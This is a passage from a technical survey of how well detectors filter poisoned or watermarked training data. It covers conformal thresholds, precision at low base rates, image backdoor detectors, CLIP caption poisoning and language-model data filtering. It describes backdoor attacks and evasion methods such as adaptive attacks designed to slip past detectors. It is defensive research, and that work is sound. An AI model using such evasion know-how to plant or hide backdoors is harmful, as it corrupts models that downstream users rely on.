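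A developer with a reference set can instead set the threshold at a score that only 5% of the clean samples exceed. *TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) does this for a detector that screens queries to an image classifier, using 200 clean images per class and a separate threshold for each class. It uses the same images to fit the detector and set the thresholds. Detectors tend to give lower anomaly scores to the samples they were fitted on than to new ones, so more than 5% of new clean images might exceed the threshold. The effect seems small here, since the paper's results for four tests with existing attacks imply false-positive rates of 4% to 6%.

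*Conformal* methods avoid this problem and come with a guarantee. The developer splits the clean samples into two parts, fits the detector on one part and uses it to score the other, called the calibration set. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, compare each new sample x with the n calibration samples. With higher scores meaning more suspicious, the p-value is

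p(x) = (1 + number of calibration samples that score at least as high as x) / (n + 1)

The filter removes x if p(x) is at most α, the highest false-positive rate the developer will accept. With 199 calibration samples and α = 5%, it removes x if at most 9 of those samples score as high as x or higher.

This works because a clean x is equally likely to have any rank among the 200 clean samples, which now include x, so it has a 10/200 = 5% chance of being in the top ten. The argument doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) states that if there are no ties, the false-positive rate is also greater than α − 1/(n + 1).

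The argument assumes that the clean training samples and the calibration samples are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. If the developer filmed the calibration clips in a studio and the training clips come from people's phones, the detector may score all the phone clips as unusual. The filter could then discard far more than 5% of them, even if none of them were modified.

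Even with exchangeable samples, the 5% false-positive rate is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With 199 samples, the actual rate will be between about 2.4% and 8.4% for 95% of calibration sets. With 1,999 samples, the range narrows to about 4% to 6%. Bates and colleagues also construct stricter p-values that are valid for the developer's own calibration set with a probability chosen in advance, such as 90%, but a filter that uses them may catch fewer outliers.

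Meeting the 5% limit doesn't guarantee that the filter catches modified samples. A detector that scored samples at random would also meet the limit, and it would catch 5% of the modified samples.

*When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reverses the guarantee. Its filter looks for poison among captioned images by comparing each doubtful pair with a set of pairs presumed to be poisoned. The guarantee then limits the share of poisoned pairs that the filter lets through, but not the false positives. Exchangeability is harder to defend here because the reference set consists of the pairs whose image and caption match worst. That set may contain some clean pairs, and its poisoned pairs may not be typical.

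### The Data Taggants watermark

*Data Taggants* (Bouaziz, Usunier and El Mhamdi, 2025) tested several detectors on a clean-label watermark for image datasets. The dataset's owner creates ten secret *keys*, each an image of random pixels with a randomly chosen label. The owner never publishes the keys, but slightly changes some of the dataset's images so that training on them affects a model in a similar way to training on the keys. Each key has its own group of modified images, all from the class that the key's label names.

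To audit a suspect model, the owner runs it on the keys and counts how often a key's label is among the model's top ten predictions. For a model trained on other data, this should happen only by chance, or for about 1% of the keys with ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs with 1,000 classes.

Bouaziz and colleagues modified 0.1% of ImageNet, or about 1,281 of 1.28 million images, and changed no pixel value by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. Models trained on this data gave the right label among their top ten answers for 87.5% of the keys on average. The audit had a true-positive rate of 1.0 and a false-positive rate of 0.0 over four runs, and the models were as accurate as models trained on the original images. In some tests where the developer's network and image augmentation both differed from the owner's, models succeeded on only 7.5% to 15% of the keys. When the owner protected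 half of the classes and the developer dropped 20% of the images in them, the model still succeeded on 72.5% of the keys.

Most of the modified images look normal, and some have faint patterns that could pass for film grain, but a detector may still find them. *Targeted Data Poisoning for Black-Box Audio Datasets Ownership Verification* (2025), by the same researchers, adapts the method to sound. They judged stealth only by listening and by measuring how quiet the changes were relative to the recordings, and did not run a detector. They heard artefacts in some recordings.

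### Detection rates and the chance rate

For the images, the researchers did run detectors. The first version of their paper, from 2024, gave the share of all images and the share of modified images that three poison detectors flagged. The spectral method is the spectral signatures detector of Tran and colleagues. The last three columns of this table are calculated from those percentages:

| Detector | All images flagged | Modified images flagged | Modified images expected by chance | Modified images caught | z |
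|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | 7.7% | 6.9% | 99 | 88 | −1.1 |
| Activation clustering | 51.2% | 48.7% | 656 | 624 | −1.8 |
| Spectral method | 10.8% | 12.7% | 138 | 163 | 2.2 |

Activation clustering has by far the highest detection rate, at 48.7%. However, it flagged more than half of the whole dataset, so the chance rate was higher, at 51.2%. A detection rate has to be compared with the chance rate to tell whether the detector threatens the watermark.

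Only the spectral method did better than chance, and the margin is small enough to be luck. If each of the 1,281 modified images independently had a 10.8% chance of being flagged, the standard error of the detection rate would be √(0.108 × 0.892 / 1,281), or 0.87 percentage points. The observed difference is 1.9 points, so

z = 1.9 / 0.87 ≈ 2.2

A difference at least this large in either direction would occur by luck about 3% of the time. But testing three detectors gave three chances for a lucky result. Multiplying by three to account for this (the Bonferroni correction) gives about 9%, above the usual 5% limit.

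The calculation also wrongly treats the 1,281 images as independent. They come in ten groups of about 128, and all images in a group share a label and a key. The spectral method scores each class separately, so if it picks a direction in which one group stands out, it will flag many images from that group together. Even a correlation of 0.01 between the outcomes of images in the same group would lower z from 2.2 to about 1.5.

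The percentages in the paper's table refer to "total data", which most naturally means all of ImageNet. If the researchers instead ran the detectors only on the ten or so classes with modified images, the pool would be about 12,800 images. Because a tenth of those would be modified, z would be 2.3 instead of 2.2, which would not change the conclusion.

Even if the difference is real, it is too small to be much use. Assuming independence, the 95% confidence interval for the spectral method's detection rate is about 10.9% to 14.5%. Even at the upper end, a developer who used it to discard a tenth of ImageNet would still train on more than 85% of the modified images.

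The pool affects another result in the 2024 version much more. The researchers ran a k-NN detector on features from a model trained on the original, unmodified images. Even with the best choice of k, the 1,000 images with the highest anomaly scores included less than 1.1% of the modified images, or at most 14. The researchers concluded that the detector did not detect the watermark.

Whether finding 14 modified images in the top 1,000 beats chance depends on how many images the detector ranked. If it ranked all 1.28 million, the chance rate is 1,000 / 1,281,000, or 0.08%, so about one modified image should be in the top 1,000 by luck and 14 is far more than expected. If it ranked only the ten or so classes with modified images, the chance rate is 7.8%, and the detector should have found about 78 by luck.

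The smaller pool seems more likely, because the researchers assumed this hypothetical developer knew which classes contained modified images. A result below chance would also make sense for a k-NN detector, since similar modified images can make one another look normal. But the paper doesn't state the size of the pool, so the 1.1% could mean that the detector is a promising start or that it does worse than chance. Either way, it isn't yet a good filter, since it leaves at least 1,267 of the 1,281 modified images in the data.

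### AUROC and low false-positive rates

A single detection rate depends on the chosen threshold. The 2025 version of the paper avoids this by showing *ROC curves* for the three poison detectors. A ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold, or another setting of the detector, varies. Random guessing gives the diagonal, where the two rates are equal. The curves for the watermark are close to the diagonal, and Bouaziz and colleagues conclude that none of the three detectors does much better than guessing. This version no longer includes the k-NN test.

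AUROC is the area under the ROC curve and summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen modified sample scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing always gives 50%, however many samples a filter removes, so AUROC needs no separate chance baseline.

However, AUROC gives equal weight to thresholds that nobody would use. Imagine two detectors:

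- Detector A gives 90% of the modified samples higher scores than any clean sample, and scores the other 10% as if they were clean. Its AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%.
- Detector B scores every modified sample above 95% of the clean samples and below the remaining 5%. Its AUROC is also 95%.

If the developer is willing to lose 1% of the clean data, detector A catches about 90% of the modified samples and detector B catches none. For this reason, many researchers also report the true-positive rate at a fixed low false-positive rate, such as 1%. How low the false-positive rate should be depends on the dataset. In ImageNet, 1% of the clean images is about 12,800, ten times the number of modified images in the Data Taggants test.

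Chen and colleagues measure what share of clean pairs a filter loses when it must catch all the poisoned ones. Averaged over the attacks they tried, the share is 5.79%, with an AUROC of 98.67%. The test is demanding because one well-hidden poisoned pair is enough to ruin the result. It is also somewhat optimistic, because finding the threshold that just catches the last poisoned pair requires knowing which pairs are poisoned.

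### When a detector does worse than random

Both versions of the Data Taggants paper also test DBSCAN, which marks isolated samples as noise. It gives no graded scores, so the researchers varied its threshold to get a curve. The 2024 version used features from a model trained on the original images, while the 2025 version used features from a model trained on the watermarked images. In both cases DBSCAN did significantly worse than random, meaning it flagged a smaller share of the modified images than of the clean ones.

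Bouaziz and colleagues looked through the clusters by hand and found that some contained many modified images. Their explanation is that these images have similar features, so they form their own clusters instead of standing out as isolated points.

An undetectable modification would give an AUROC of about 50%. An AUROC of 30% means that the score contains information about which samples are modified, but the detector tends to rate them as less anomalous than clean samples. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 70%, so an AUROC of 30% is not especially strong evidence of stealth.

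Reversing DBSCAN would not produce a practical filter by itself, though. Suppose that it marks 20% of the clean images and 5% of the modified ones as noise (invented numbers). A developer who keeps only the noise removes 95% of the modified images, but also 80% of the clean ones. To avoid this, they would need to tell the suspicious clusters from the ordinary ones. Bouaziz and colleagues suggest inspecting clusters by eye, which takes less work than inspecting individual images, but they leave this for future research. Activation clustering also looks for suspicious groups within a class, and it failed on this watermark. It flagged about half of the images, so it probably split most classes along a natural difference unrelated to the watermark.

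A developer also has to know whether the score needs reversing. *Testing the Test* (Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues, 2026) treated each class of a dataset in turn as the anomaly and the other classes as normal, using k-NN, an isolation forest and the local outlier factor as detectors. With the raw pixels of CIFAR-10, the AUROC was below 50% in 43% of cases on average. For those classes, the supposed anomalies were closer to the bulk of the normal images than many normal images were. Reversing the score would have improved detection for these classes but worsened it for most of the others.

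A developer who doesn't know what kind of modification to expect can't use AUROC to choose the score's direction, because calculating AUROC requires knowing which samples are modified. They could discard samples with unusually low scores as well as those with unusually high ones, but they would lose more clean data. A researcher testing a watermark knows which samples are modified and could report whether the reversed score finds them. For a fair result, they should choose the direction on one set of modified samples and measure the detection rate on another.

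### Why most flagged samples are clean

Suppose that a detector catches 90% of modified images and flags only 5% of clean ones. This is far better than anything in the Data Taggants test. If a developer runs it on 1.28 million images of which 0.1% are modified, it flags

- 90% of the 1,280 modified images, which is 1,152, and
- 5% of the 1,278,720 clean images, which is 63,936.

That makes about 65,000 flagged images, of which 1.8% are modified. The share of flagged samples that are really modified is called the *precision*. If π is the share of modified samples in the data (the *base rate*), then

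precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. AUROC and the two rates don't depend on π, but precision does, so a precision measured on an artificial mixture can be very misleading. Mo and colleagues tested their detector on 1,000 poisoned and 1,000 clean images. For one attack on CIFAR-10 they report a precision of 94.0% and an F1 score, which combines precision and the true-positive rate, of 93.7%. These figures imply that the detector caught about 934 of the poisoned images and flagged about 60 of the clean ones. If only one query in 1,000 carried a trigger, the same detector would have a precision of 1.5%.

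Chen and colleagues used a more realistic base rate of 0.5%. At that rate, a filter that catches every poisoned pair and flags 5.79% of the clean pairs has a precision of only 8%.

| Case | Base rate | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mo and colleagues, as tested | 50% | 93.4% | 6.0% | 94% |
| Same detector, rarer triggers | 0.1% | 93.4% | 6.0% | 1.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.5% | 100% | 5.79% | 8% |
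| ImageNet example | 0.1% | 90% | 5% | 1.8% |
| ImageNet example, fewer false positives | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% | 50% |

The last row shows that the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.09% for half of the flagged images to be modified ones.

A developer who needs high precision can limit the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of clean samples among those flagged. To keep this rate at or below a chosen limit q, the usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values of all m samples from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, and flags the first k samples. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that conformal p-values are not independent, because they all come from the same calibration set. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still keeps the false discovery rate within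 the limit on average across calibration sets.

This precision requires a lot of clean data. To flag 0.1% of the images with a false discovery rate of 10%, each flagged image must have a p-value of at most 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001. The lowest possible conformal p-value with n calibration images is 1/(n + 1), so the developer needs at least 9,999 calibration images. With exactly that many, every flagged image would have to score higher than all the calibration images.

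How much low precision matters depends on what the developer does with flagged samples. When precision is low, a single flag is not enough evidence to accuse a contributor. In the ImageNet example, a flagged image has a 98% chance of being clean. If each contributor supplied 100 images and the false positives were spread evenly, more than 99% of honest contributors would have at least one flagged image.

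The number of flags per contributor is more informative. A contributor who modified all 100 of their images would have about 90 flagged, compared with about 5 for an honest contributor. But an honest contributor with an unusual camera or subject might also have 90 flagged, because their images are not exchangeable with the calibration set.

Combining the p-values of many images can also cause too many false alarms, because the p-values all depend on the same calibration set. If that set contains unusually few high scores, all the p-values are too low at once, and a method that treats them as independent overstates the evidence. Bates and colleagues show that Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values, has this problem. With three new samples for every calibration sample, and both sets large, a test meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 20.5% of the time.

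Low precision is much less of a problem for filtering, because the developer doesn't have to be right about any particular image. In the example, they lose 5% of their clean data and remove 90% of the modified images, whereas discarding the same number of images at random would remove only about 5% of the modified ones. This may well be worthwhile if clean images are plentiful, but less so if the false positives are concentrated in a rare category, like the 30 clips of an unusual sport. The filter could then remove most of that category while the overall false-positive rate stayed at 5%. It also leaves 128 modified images in the training set, which may still be enough to poison the model or preserve the watermark.

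## Image data: which samples are caught and what survives retraining

Detectors do much better on backdoor poison than they did on the Data Taggants watermark, because the poisoned images usually share a trigger that the network learns to rely on. But a detector that catches every poisoned image from one attack may miss all of those from another.

### Nine detectors and twelve attacks

Yang and colleagues compared their detector, SCR, with eight older ones on three collections of small photographs: CIFAR-10 with 10 classes, CIFAR-100 with 100 and Tiny ImageNet with 200. They ran twelve backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on each of the others, poisoning between 0.1% and 5% of the images. The features came from a ResNet-18 network trained on the poisoned data. Detectors that need clean images got 30 per class, and every figure is an average of ten runs. These are the results for CIFAR-10:

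| Detector | Poison caught (average) | Clean images flagged (average) | Attacks with less than 80% caught | Lowest share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 99.7% | 2.0% | 0 of 12 | 98.2% |
| SPECTRE | 86.0% | 3.1% | 2 | 37.5% |
| SAM-Beatrix | 83.2% | 5.0% | 5 | 63.7% |
| Beatrix | 81.2% | 3.9% | 4 | 40.8% |
| Confusion Training | 80.3% | 2.8% | 2 | 0% |
| PSBD | 74.1% | 19.9% | 3 | 0.2% |
| AGPD | 71.2% | 4.1% | 4 | 0% |
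| FLARE | 41.3% | 10.3% | 7 | 0% |
| SCAn | 40.0% | 0.0% | 7 | 0% |

The averages are a poor guide to what a developer would get, because results vary widely by attack. Confusion Training, for example, trains a network on the suspicious data together with clean images given random wrong labels. The wrong labels make ordinary features useless for prediction, but triggers still work, so the samples the network continues to fit are suspicious. This method caught more than 90% of the poison from nine attacks, 83% from another, and none from the remaining two, BPP and Adap-Blend. BPP reduces the number of colours in an image, and Adap-Blend is designed to make poisoned samples look like clean ones in feature space.

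SCAn's results are even more all-or-nothing. It first tries to identify the poisoned class. For five attacks it chose correctly and caught 96% of the poison on average, while flagging almost no clean images. For the other seven it chose the wrong class, which counts as 0% in the table.

A detector can catch an attack on one dataset and miss it on another. Confusion Training missed all of the BPP poison on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but caught 99.1% of it on Tiny ImageNet. With BAAT, an attack whose trigger is a visual attribute that looks different in each image, it caught 100% of the poison on CIFAR-10, 98% on CIFAR-100 and 0% on Tiny ImageNet. On every dataset, each of the eight older detectors caught less than 80% of the poison from at least one attack, while SCR caught at least 98.2% from every attack.

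### Class screening and its false positives

SCR looks for a shift in the features that many samples of a class share, after subtracting what clean samples can explain. Before flagging anything, it compares the strength of this shift across classes:

Z_c = (U_c − median of U) / MAD

U_c is the length of the shift in class c, divided by the square root of the number of features. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance between a class's U and the median U. SCR inspects a class's samples only if Z_c is above 10. It then uses the clean references to set a threshold that about 1% of clean samples should exceed.

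When Yang and colleagues left out the class screening, SCR caught about as much poison as before, but its false-positive rate rose from at most 2% to 47% on CIFAR-10, 56% on CIFAR-100 and 63% on Tiny ImageNet. This happens because SCR fits the direction of the shift to the samples it inspects. Even in a clean class, it finds some accidental pattern, and the inspected samples score higher along that direction than the references, which weren't used to fit it.

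SCR's other steps matter too. When Yang and colleagues subtracted only the most similar reference instead of a weighted average, SCR caught 18% of the poison on CIFAR-10 and none on the other two datasets. Scoring samples by their distance from the weighted average, regardless of direction, caught 70%, 16% and 25% of the poison on the three datasets.

With unpoisoned data, no class passed the screening, so SCR removed nothing. With poisoned data, the average false-positive rate is low, but the loss of clean images is concentrated. In the BAAT test on CIFAR-10, 500 of the 5,000 images in one class were poisoned, and Yang and colleagues show that only this class passed the screening. SCR caught all 500 poisoned images and flagged 2.44% of all clean images, or about 1,200. If these all came from the attacked class, SCR discarded 27% of that class's clean images, far more than the intended 1%.

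### How the test was set up

The main comparison includes only attacks that succeed more than 80% of the time on an unfiltered model. Three attacks didn't reach this level on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, so Yang and colleagues excluded them for those datasets. This makes sense for a security test, since an attack that doesn't work poses little threat. But triggers that a network has barely learned may be harder to find, so the results may not hold for weaker modifications. These include some data watermarks, which can be much weaker than a successful backdoor and still leave enough of a trace for an audit.

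SCR also assumes that the attacker has a single target class, because the screening flags classes that stand out from the rest. If most classes showed similar shifts, the median would rise and none would stand out.

SPECTRE's 86% is probably optimistic, because it was given the target class and the amount of poison. SCR needs 30 clean images per class, which is 300 for CIFAR-10 but 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet, and it detected noticeably less with very few of these per class. SCR is also Yang and colleagues' own method. Its lead is too large to be luck, but an independent test with attacks they did not choose would be more convincing. They tested an attack designed specifically against SCR separately, and the averages leave it out.

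### The same detector in another study

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, also tested Confusion Training on CIFAR-10 and got much worse results. They made one class larger than the other nine and let the attacker relabel images from the small classes as the large one. These are the rates for BadNets, with the share of poison caught followed by the share of clean images flagged:

| Detector | Large class 2 times the size of the others | Large class 100 times the size of the others |
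|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 55.6% / 1.2% | 29.7% / 5.3% |
| Activation clustering | 56.1% / 16.1% | 39.2% / 0.4% |
| Confusion Training | 75.1% / 12.6% | 0.0% / 14.0% |
| SCALE-UP | 95.8% / 44.0% | 90.7% / 45.3% |
| TED | 96.2% / 4.8% | 76.9% / 9.3% |
| RPP | 96.7% / 3.2% | 100.0% / 9.2% |

Yang and colleagues had reported 95.2% and 4.0% for Confusion Training against BadNets, with classes of equal size. Class sizes are an obvious reason for the difference. Lin and colleagues argue that many detectors rely on statistics of whole classes, and that these are dominated by the large class and unreliable for small ones. If the large class has 5,000 images, each small class in the last column has 50.

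But the detector did much worse even when the large class was only twice the size of the others, so other differences may matter too. "BadNets" usually means a small patch, as Yang and colleagues describe it, but Lin and colleagues used a chessboard pattern. The two studies also used different versions of the ResNet-18 network. Lin and colleagues kept each detector's recommended settings and did not adjust them for unequal classes. A developer with unequal classes might get better results by tuning the settings, although this is difficult without knowing which samples are poisoned.

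The relative difficulty of detecting different attacks may be more consistent across studies than the detection rates are. TED, originally a detector for queries, follows an input through the layers of a network and checks which samples are its nearest neighbours at each layer. Le and colleagues report that it is particularly weak against the Trojan attack and two adaptive attacks, Ada-Patch and Ada-Blend. In Lin and colleagues' tests, TED had its lowest detection rates on these three attacks, both with mildly unequal classes (76.5%, 86.0% and 83.9%) and with very unequal ones (38.7%, 50.5% and 49.4%).

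Lin and colleagues' own detector, RPP, avoids class statistics. It adds random noise to an image several times, three by default, and measures how much the predicted probabilities change:

change(x) = (1/J) Σ_j max_k |p_k(x) − p_k(x + ε_j)|

where J is the number of noisy copies, ε_j is the noise in copy j and p_k is the probability of class k. A trigger tends to keep the prediction stable, so RPP flags images whose predictions change unusually *little*. Averaged over ten attacks, it caught 91% of the poison with mildly unequal classes and 71% with very unequal ones. In tests with two attackers who knew how RPP works, it caught 99.7% and 90.0% with equal classes, but only 46.5% and 59.7% when one class was 200 times the size of the others.

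RPP uses a conformal threshold based on 100 clean images, which should keep the false-positive rate to about 6%. The actual rate averaged 11% with mildly unequal classes and 13% with very unequal ones. A likely cause is that RPP inspects the same images its model was trained on. Networks tend to give more stable predictions for images they have trained on than for new ones, such as the 100 calibration images. Clean training images would then look suspiciously stable, and the exchangeability that the guarantee requires would not hold.

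Lin and colleagues also present a theorem that RPP is certain to catch poisoned samples whose trigger exceeds a given size, but their proof shows only that RPP misses triggers below that size. RPP flags samples whose predictions change little, so a guarantee of detection would need an upper limit on how much a poisoned sample's predictions change. The proof derives a lower limit instead.

### Captioned images from the web

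In Huang and colleagues' tests on captioned images, general-purpose outlier detectors did better than detectors designed to find poisoned data. With a ResNet-50 network, k-NN and the simplified local outlier factor had an AUROC of at least 96.7% on all ten attacks. Anti-Backdoor Learning, which flags samples with a low training loss, scored between 28% and 64%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the loss is a noisy signal for CLIP because CLIP learns by comparing each image and caption with the others in a random batch. The same pair can have a high or low loss depending on the rest of the batch.

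The amount of poison also helps explain why simple outlier detectors worked so well. Because CLIP can learn a backdoor from very few examples, Huang and colleagues poisoned only 0.01% to 0.1% of the data, so poisoned pairs were rare enough in each random batch to stand out. By contrast, most of the attacks on CIFAR-10 put 500 or more poisoned images in a single class, where they can be each other's neighbours.

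Huang and colleagues' tests with more poison support this explanation. When they poisoned 10% of the data, the AUROC of the local outlier factor fell to 63.0% with the usual 16 neighbours. A batch of 2,048 pairs contained about 200 poisoned images, so all 16 neighbours of a poisoned image could also be poisoned. With 256 neighbours, which probably reached beyond the poisoned group, the AUROC was 99.99%.

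Another detector, local intrinsic dimensionality, measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Its AUROC was 99.3% at a poisoning rate of 0.01% but 0.3% at a rate of 1%. The poisoning rate therefore determines which end of the ranking a developer should discard.

A detector with a high AUROC can still flag many clean images. On the attack with correct captions, k-NN with ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 96.8%, but it had to flag 12.8% of the clean images to catch 95% of the poisoned samples. With the vision transformer, it had to flag 84%.

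### Training again on what is left

Because even a few missed samples may be enough for an attack, Yang and colleagues also retrained on the images that SCR kept. They compared the resulting attack success rate with the rates after deleting the same number of samples at random and after deleting all known poison:

| Deleted before retraining | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
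| Same number at random | 93.6% | 66.5% | 59.6% |
| All known poison | 1.1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| Samples flagged by SCR | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Random deletion shows whether a filter works because it picks the right samples or simply because it shrinks the dataset. Yang and colleagues' version is a strict test because it deletes as many images from each class as SCR did, which concentrates the deletions in the poisoned class. In the BAAT example, SCR deleted about 1,700 of the 5,000 images in that class, so random deletion would have removed about a third of the poison. For BadNets on CIFAR-100, where 2,500 poisoned images were added to a class with 500 clean ones, it would have removed more than 80% of the poison. The attacks still succeeded most of the time on average after random deletion.

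Deleting all known poison shows the best result that detection alone could achieve. The attack success rate doesn't fall to zero because even a model without a backdoor misclassifies some images as the target class.

This may also be why SCR appears to do slightly better than perfect removal. It discards many clean images from the target class along with the poison, which could make the new model less likely to predict that class. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the target class was 93.0% after filtering with SCR and 95.3% after perfect removal. But training on the original, unpoisoned data gave only 92.8%, so something else must also affect these figures.

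Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of captioned images with the highest outlier scores and retrained CLIP. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 0% for a small patch and from 95% to 0% for the attack with correct captions. It fell less for a photo filter used as a trigger (from 79% to 10%) and for three triggers with different targets (from 75% to 15%). Accuracy on clean images changed by at most one percentage point. They did not report a random-deletion control, but deleting 10% of the images at random would leave about 90% of the poison in place, so random deletion is unlikely to explain drops this large.

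*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) did include controls that deleted the same number of samples. Its filter also works on captioned images, but it uses public encoders instead of a model trained on the suspicious data. It ranks image-caption pairs in several ways, such as by whether similar images have similar captions and how often a phrase recurs, and looks for pairs near the top of several rankings. It also determines how much to delete. Across 19 attack set-ups, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. After retraining, the attack measure was at most 1% in 13 set-ups, but the attack still had a measurable effect in the other six despite the high average detection rate. Unlike SCR in Yang and colleagues' tests, TraceGuard also deleted data from collections that contained no poison.

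### When only the labels are wrong

*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) studies an attack that changes 1,500 of the 50,000 labels in CIFAR-10 but none of the images. The attacker chooses these labels so that training on them has a similar effect to training on images with a trigger. In one test, the resulting model classified 99.7% of truck pictures with the trigger as deer.

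Dey and Islam scored each image by the share of its 20 nearest neighbours that had a different label, and repeated this check with features from different networks. For an attack meant to turn dogs into cats, the AUROC was 54.6% with features from the model trained on the poisoned labels. It was 96.7% with DINOv2, a public network trained without labels, and 99.5% with a network of the same design as the poisoned model but trained on correct labels. Training on the wrong labels had apparently moved the mislabelled images close to others with the same label, so their labels no longer stood out.

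Activation clustering showed the opposite pattern. Within the target class, its AUROC was 90.3% with the poisoned model's features and 12.2% with DINOv2's. The method ignores labels and looks for a separate group inside a class, and that group existed only because the poisoned model had created it. For this attack, then, an outside network was better for comparing images with their labels, while a model trained on the suspicious data was better for finding hidden groups. DINOv2 already recognises the kinds of objects in CIFAR-10 very well, so its task may have been unusually easy. It might do much worse on medical scans or satellite pictures.

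In these tests, SPECTRE's results also depended on whether the poisoned class was known. With 2,728 deletions, it caught 23% of the changed labels when it removed the highest-scoring images across all classes, but 81% when it removed them only from the poisoned class. A developer who doesn't know that class has to delete a share of every class. For trucks and deer, deleting 20% of each class, or 10,000 images in total, cut attack success from 99.7% to 1.0%. The best of Dey and Islam's own audits cut it to 0.2% with 2,981 deletions. This audit compares each image with the average DINOv2 features of each class and flags it if another class fits better than its labeled one.

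For dogs and cats, the same audit left attack success at 24%, compared with 95% without filtering and 6% for a model trained on correct labels. Some dogs look enough like cats that the wrong label is plausible. Dey and Islam found 265 dog images that could be labelled as cats without the nearest-neighbour check flagging them, but no truck images that could be labelled as deer.

When several detectors each deleted 2,728 images from the dog-and-cat data, the one with the lowest AUROC of these three left the safest model:

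| Detector (using DINOv2 features) | AUROC | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour check | 96.7% | 53.6% |
| Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors | 95.9% | 67.3% |
| Comparison with class averages | 95.1% | 25.7% |

AUROC depends on the whole ranking, but each detector deleted only the top 5.5%, and the comparison with class averages put more of the changed labels in that portion. Dey and Islam also point to cases where a detector did better even on a measure that focuses on the top of the ranking, yet left a slightly worse model. These cases are weak evidence, because the gaps in attack success were only about three percentage points and results for the same filter varied by a similar amount between training runs.

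In another test, the attacker knew exactly how the audits scored images and chose labels accordingly. When 5% of the data was deleted, one audit caught 28% of the changed labels and another caught 45%. The attack success rates after retraining were 24% and 22% respectively, a difference that could easily be chance with three training runs each. Deleting nothing would have left the rate only four to five points higher. Dey and Islam conclude that removal "saturates", meaning that beyond some point, catching more poison no longer makes the model safer.

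The test supports a narrower conclusion, that a filter that catches half of the poison may reduce attack success by much less than half. Both audits left more than half of the changed labels in the data. Removing all of them should lower attack success to about 6%, the rate for a model trained on correct labels, so catching more poison must start to help again somewhere between 45% and 100%. Yang and colleagues' random deletions fit this pattern, since they removed a substantial share of the poison from some attacks and the average attack still usually worked.

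## Filters for language-model training data

Developers of language models filter their data heavily even when they have no reason to suspect poisoning. Web pages are full of menus, spam and repeated notices, and removing these makes a model better and cheaper to train. This filtering can remove modified documents before training, just as it removes many unmodified ones. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), which describes the training of a small language model on a single GPU, reports keeping 2.96 million of 9.65 million candidate records. If an owner had watermarked 100 of those records and the pipeline had removed them at the same rate as the rest, about 69 would have been lost without the pipeline detecting the watermark. The actual number would depend on the writing, because the pipeline rejects text that is very short, repetitive or full of digits.

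### Perplexity

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. *Perplexity* measures how badly it predicts a text. For a text of N tokens t_1, …, t_N,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ_i log P(t_i | t_1, …, t_(i−1)))

If a language model gives each token in a text a probability of 1/20, the text's perplexity is 20, as if the model had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens every time. Fluent prose has a lower perplexity than random characters. The pipeline for *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, uses KenLM to remove documents with high perplexity. KenLM is a program for building simple models that predict each word from the few words before it. The developers chose a separate threshold for each language by experiment.

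A filter that scores whole documents can miss a short anomaly. Suppose someone adds a random string of 10 tokens, each with a probability of 1/10,000, to a text with a perplexity of 20. If the text is 100 tokens long, the string raises the perplexity to about 35, but if it is 1,000 tokens long, the perplexity rises only to about 21, which no sensible threshold would catch. Scoring a few dozen tokens at a time avoids this problem but produces more false alarms, since ordinary documents contain part numbers, formulas and foreign names.

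Some watermarking papers report perplexity without testing a perplexity filter. In *LexiMark*, German, Antebi and colleagues (2025) replace words with less predictable synonyms and rate the resulting watermark "hard" to detect. They report a model's perplexity on a set of ordinary book passages, which was about 25% higher after training on watermarked text and 6% higher after training on unmodified text. With a rival watermark that swaps letters for lookalike characters, it was 200,000 times as high, so the developer would certainly notice that something was wrong with the data. But a developer who filters before training would calculate the perplexity of each document, which German and colleagues didn't do. It would be an obvious test for their method, because less predictable words should raise a document's perplexity.

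Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Perturb Your Data*, publish paraphrases with language-model scores close to those of the original documents. They do this so that their audit doesn't flag models that weren't trained on the data. The close scores may also make the paraphrases hard to find with a perplexity filter, but the paper doesn't report a filter test either.

### Repeated text

An *n-gram* is a sequence of n consecutive words or tokens. The simplest repetition filters reject a document if the same n-grams or lines occur too often within it. *Deduplication* looks for repetition across documents.

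Exact deduplication finds passages that occur word for word in more than one document and deletes the extra copies. Some developers set the minimum passage length at 50 tokens, while *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) compares four deduplication set-ups that all use 13. A shorter minimum finds more copied text, but also more quotations, addresses and legal phrases that many legitimate documents share.

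Fuzzy deduplication looks for documents that are nearly the same. It measures the overlap between two documents by the *Jaccard index*, where A and B are their sets of n-grams:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

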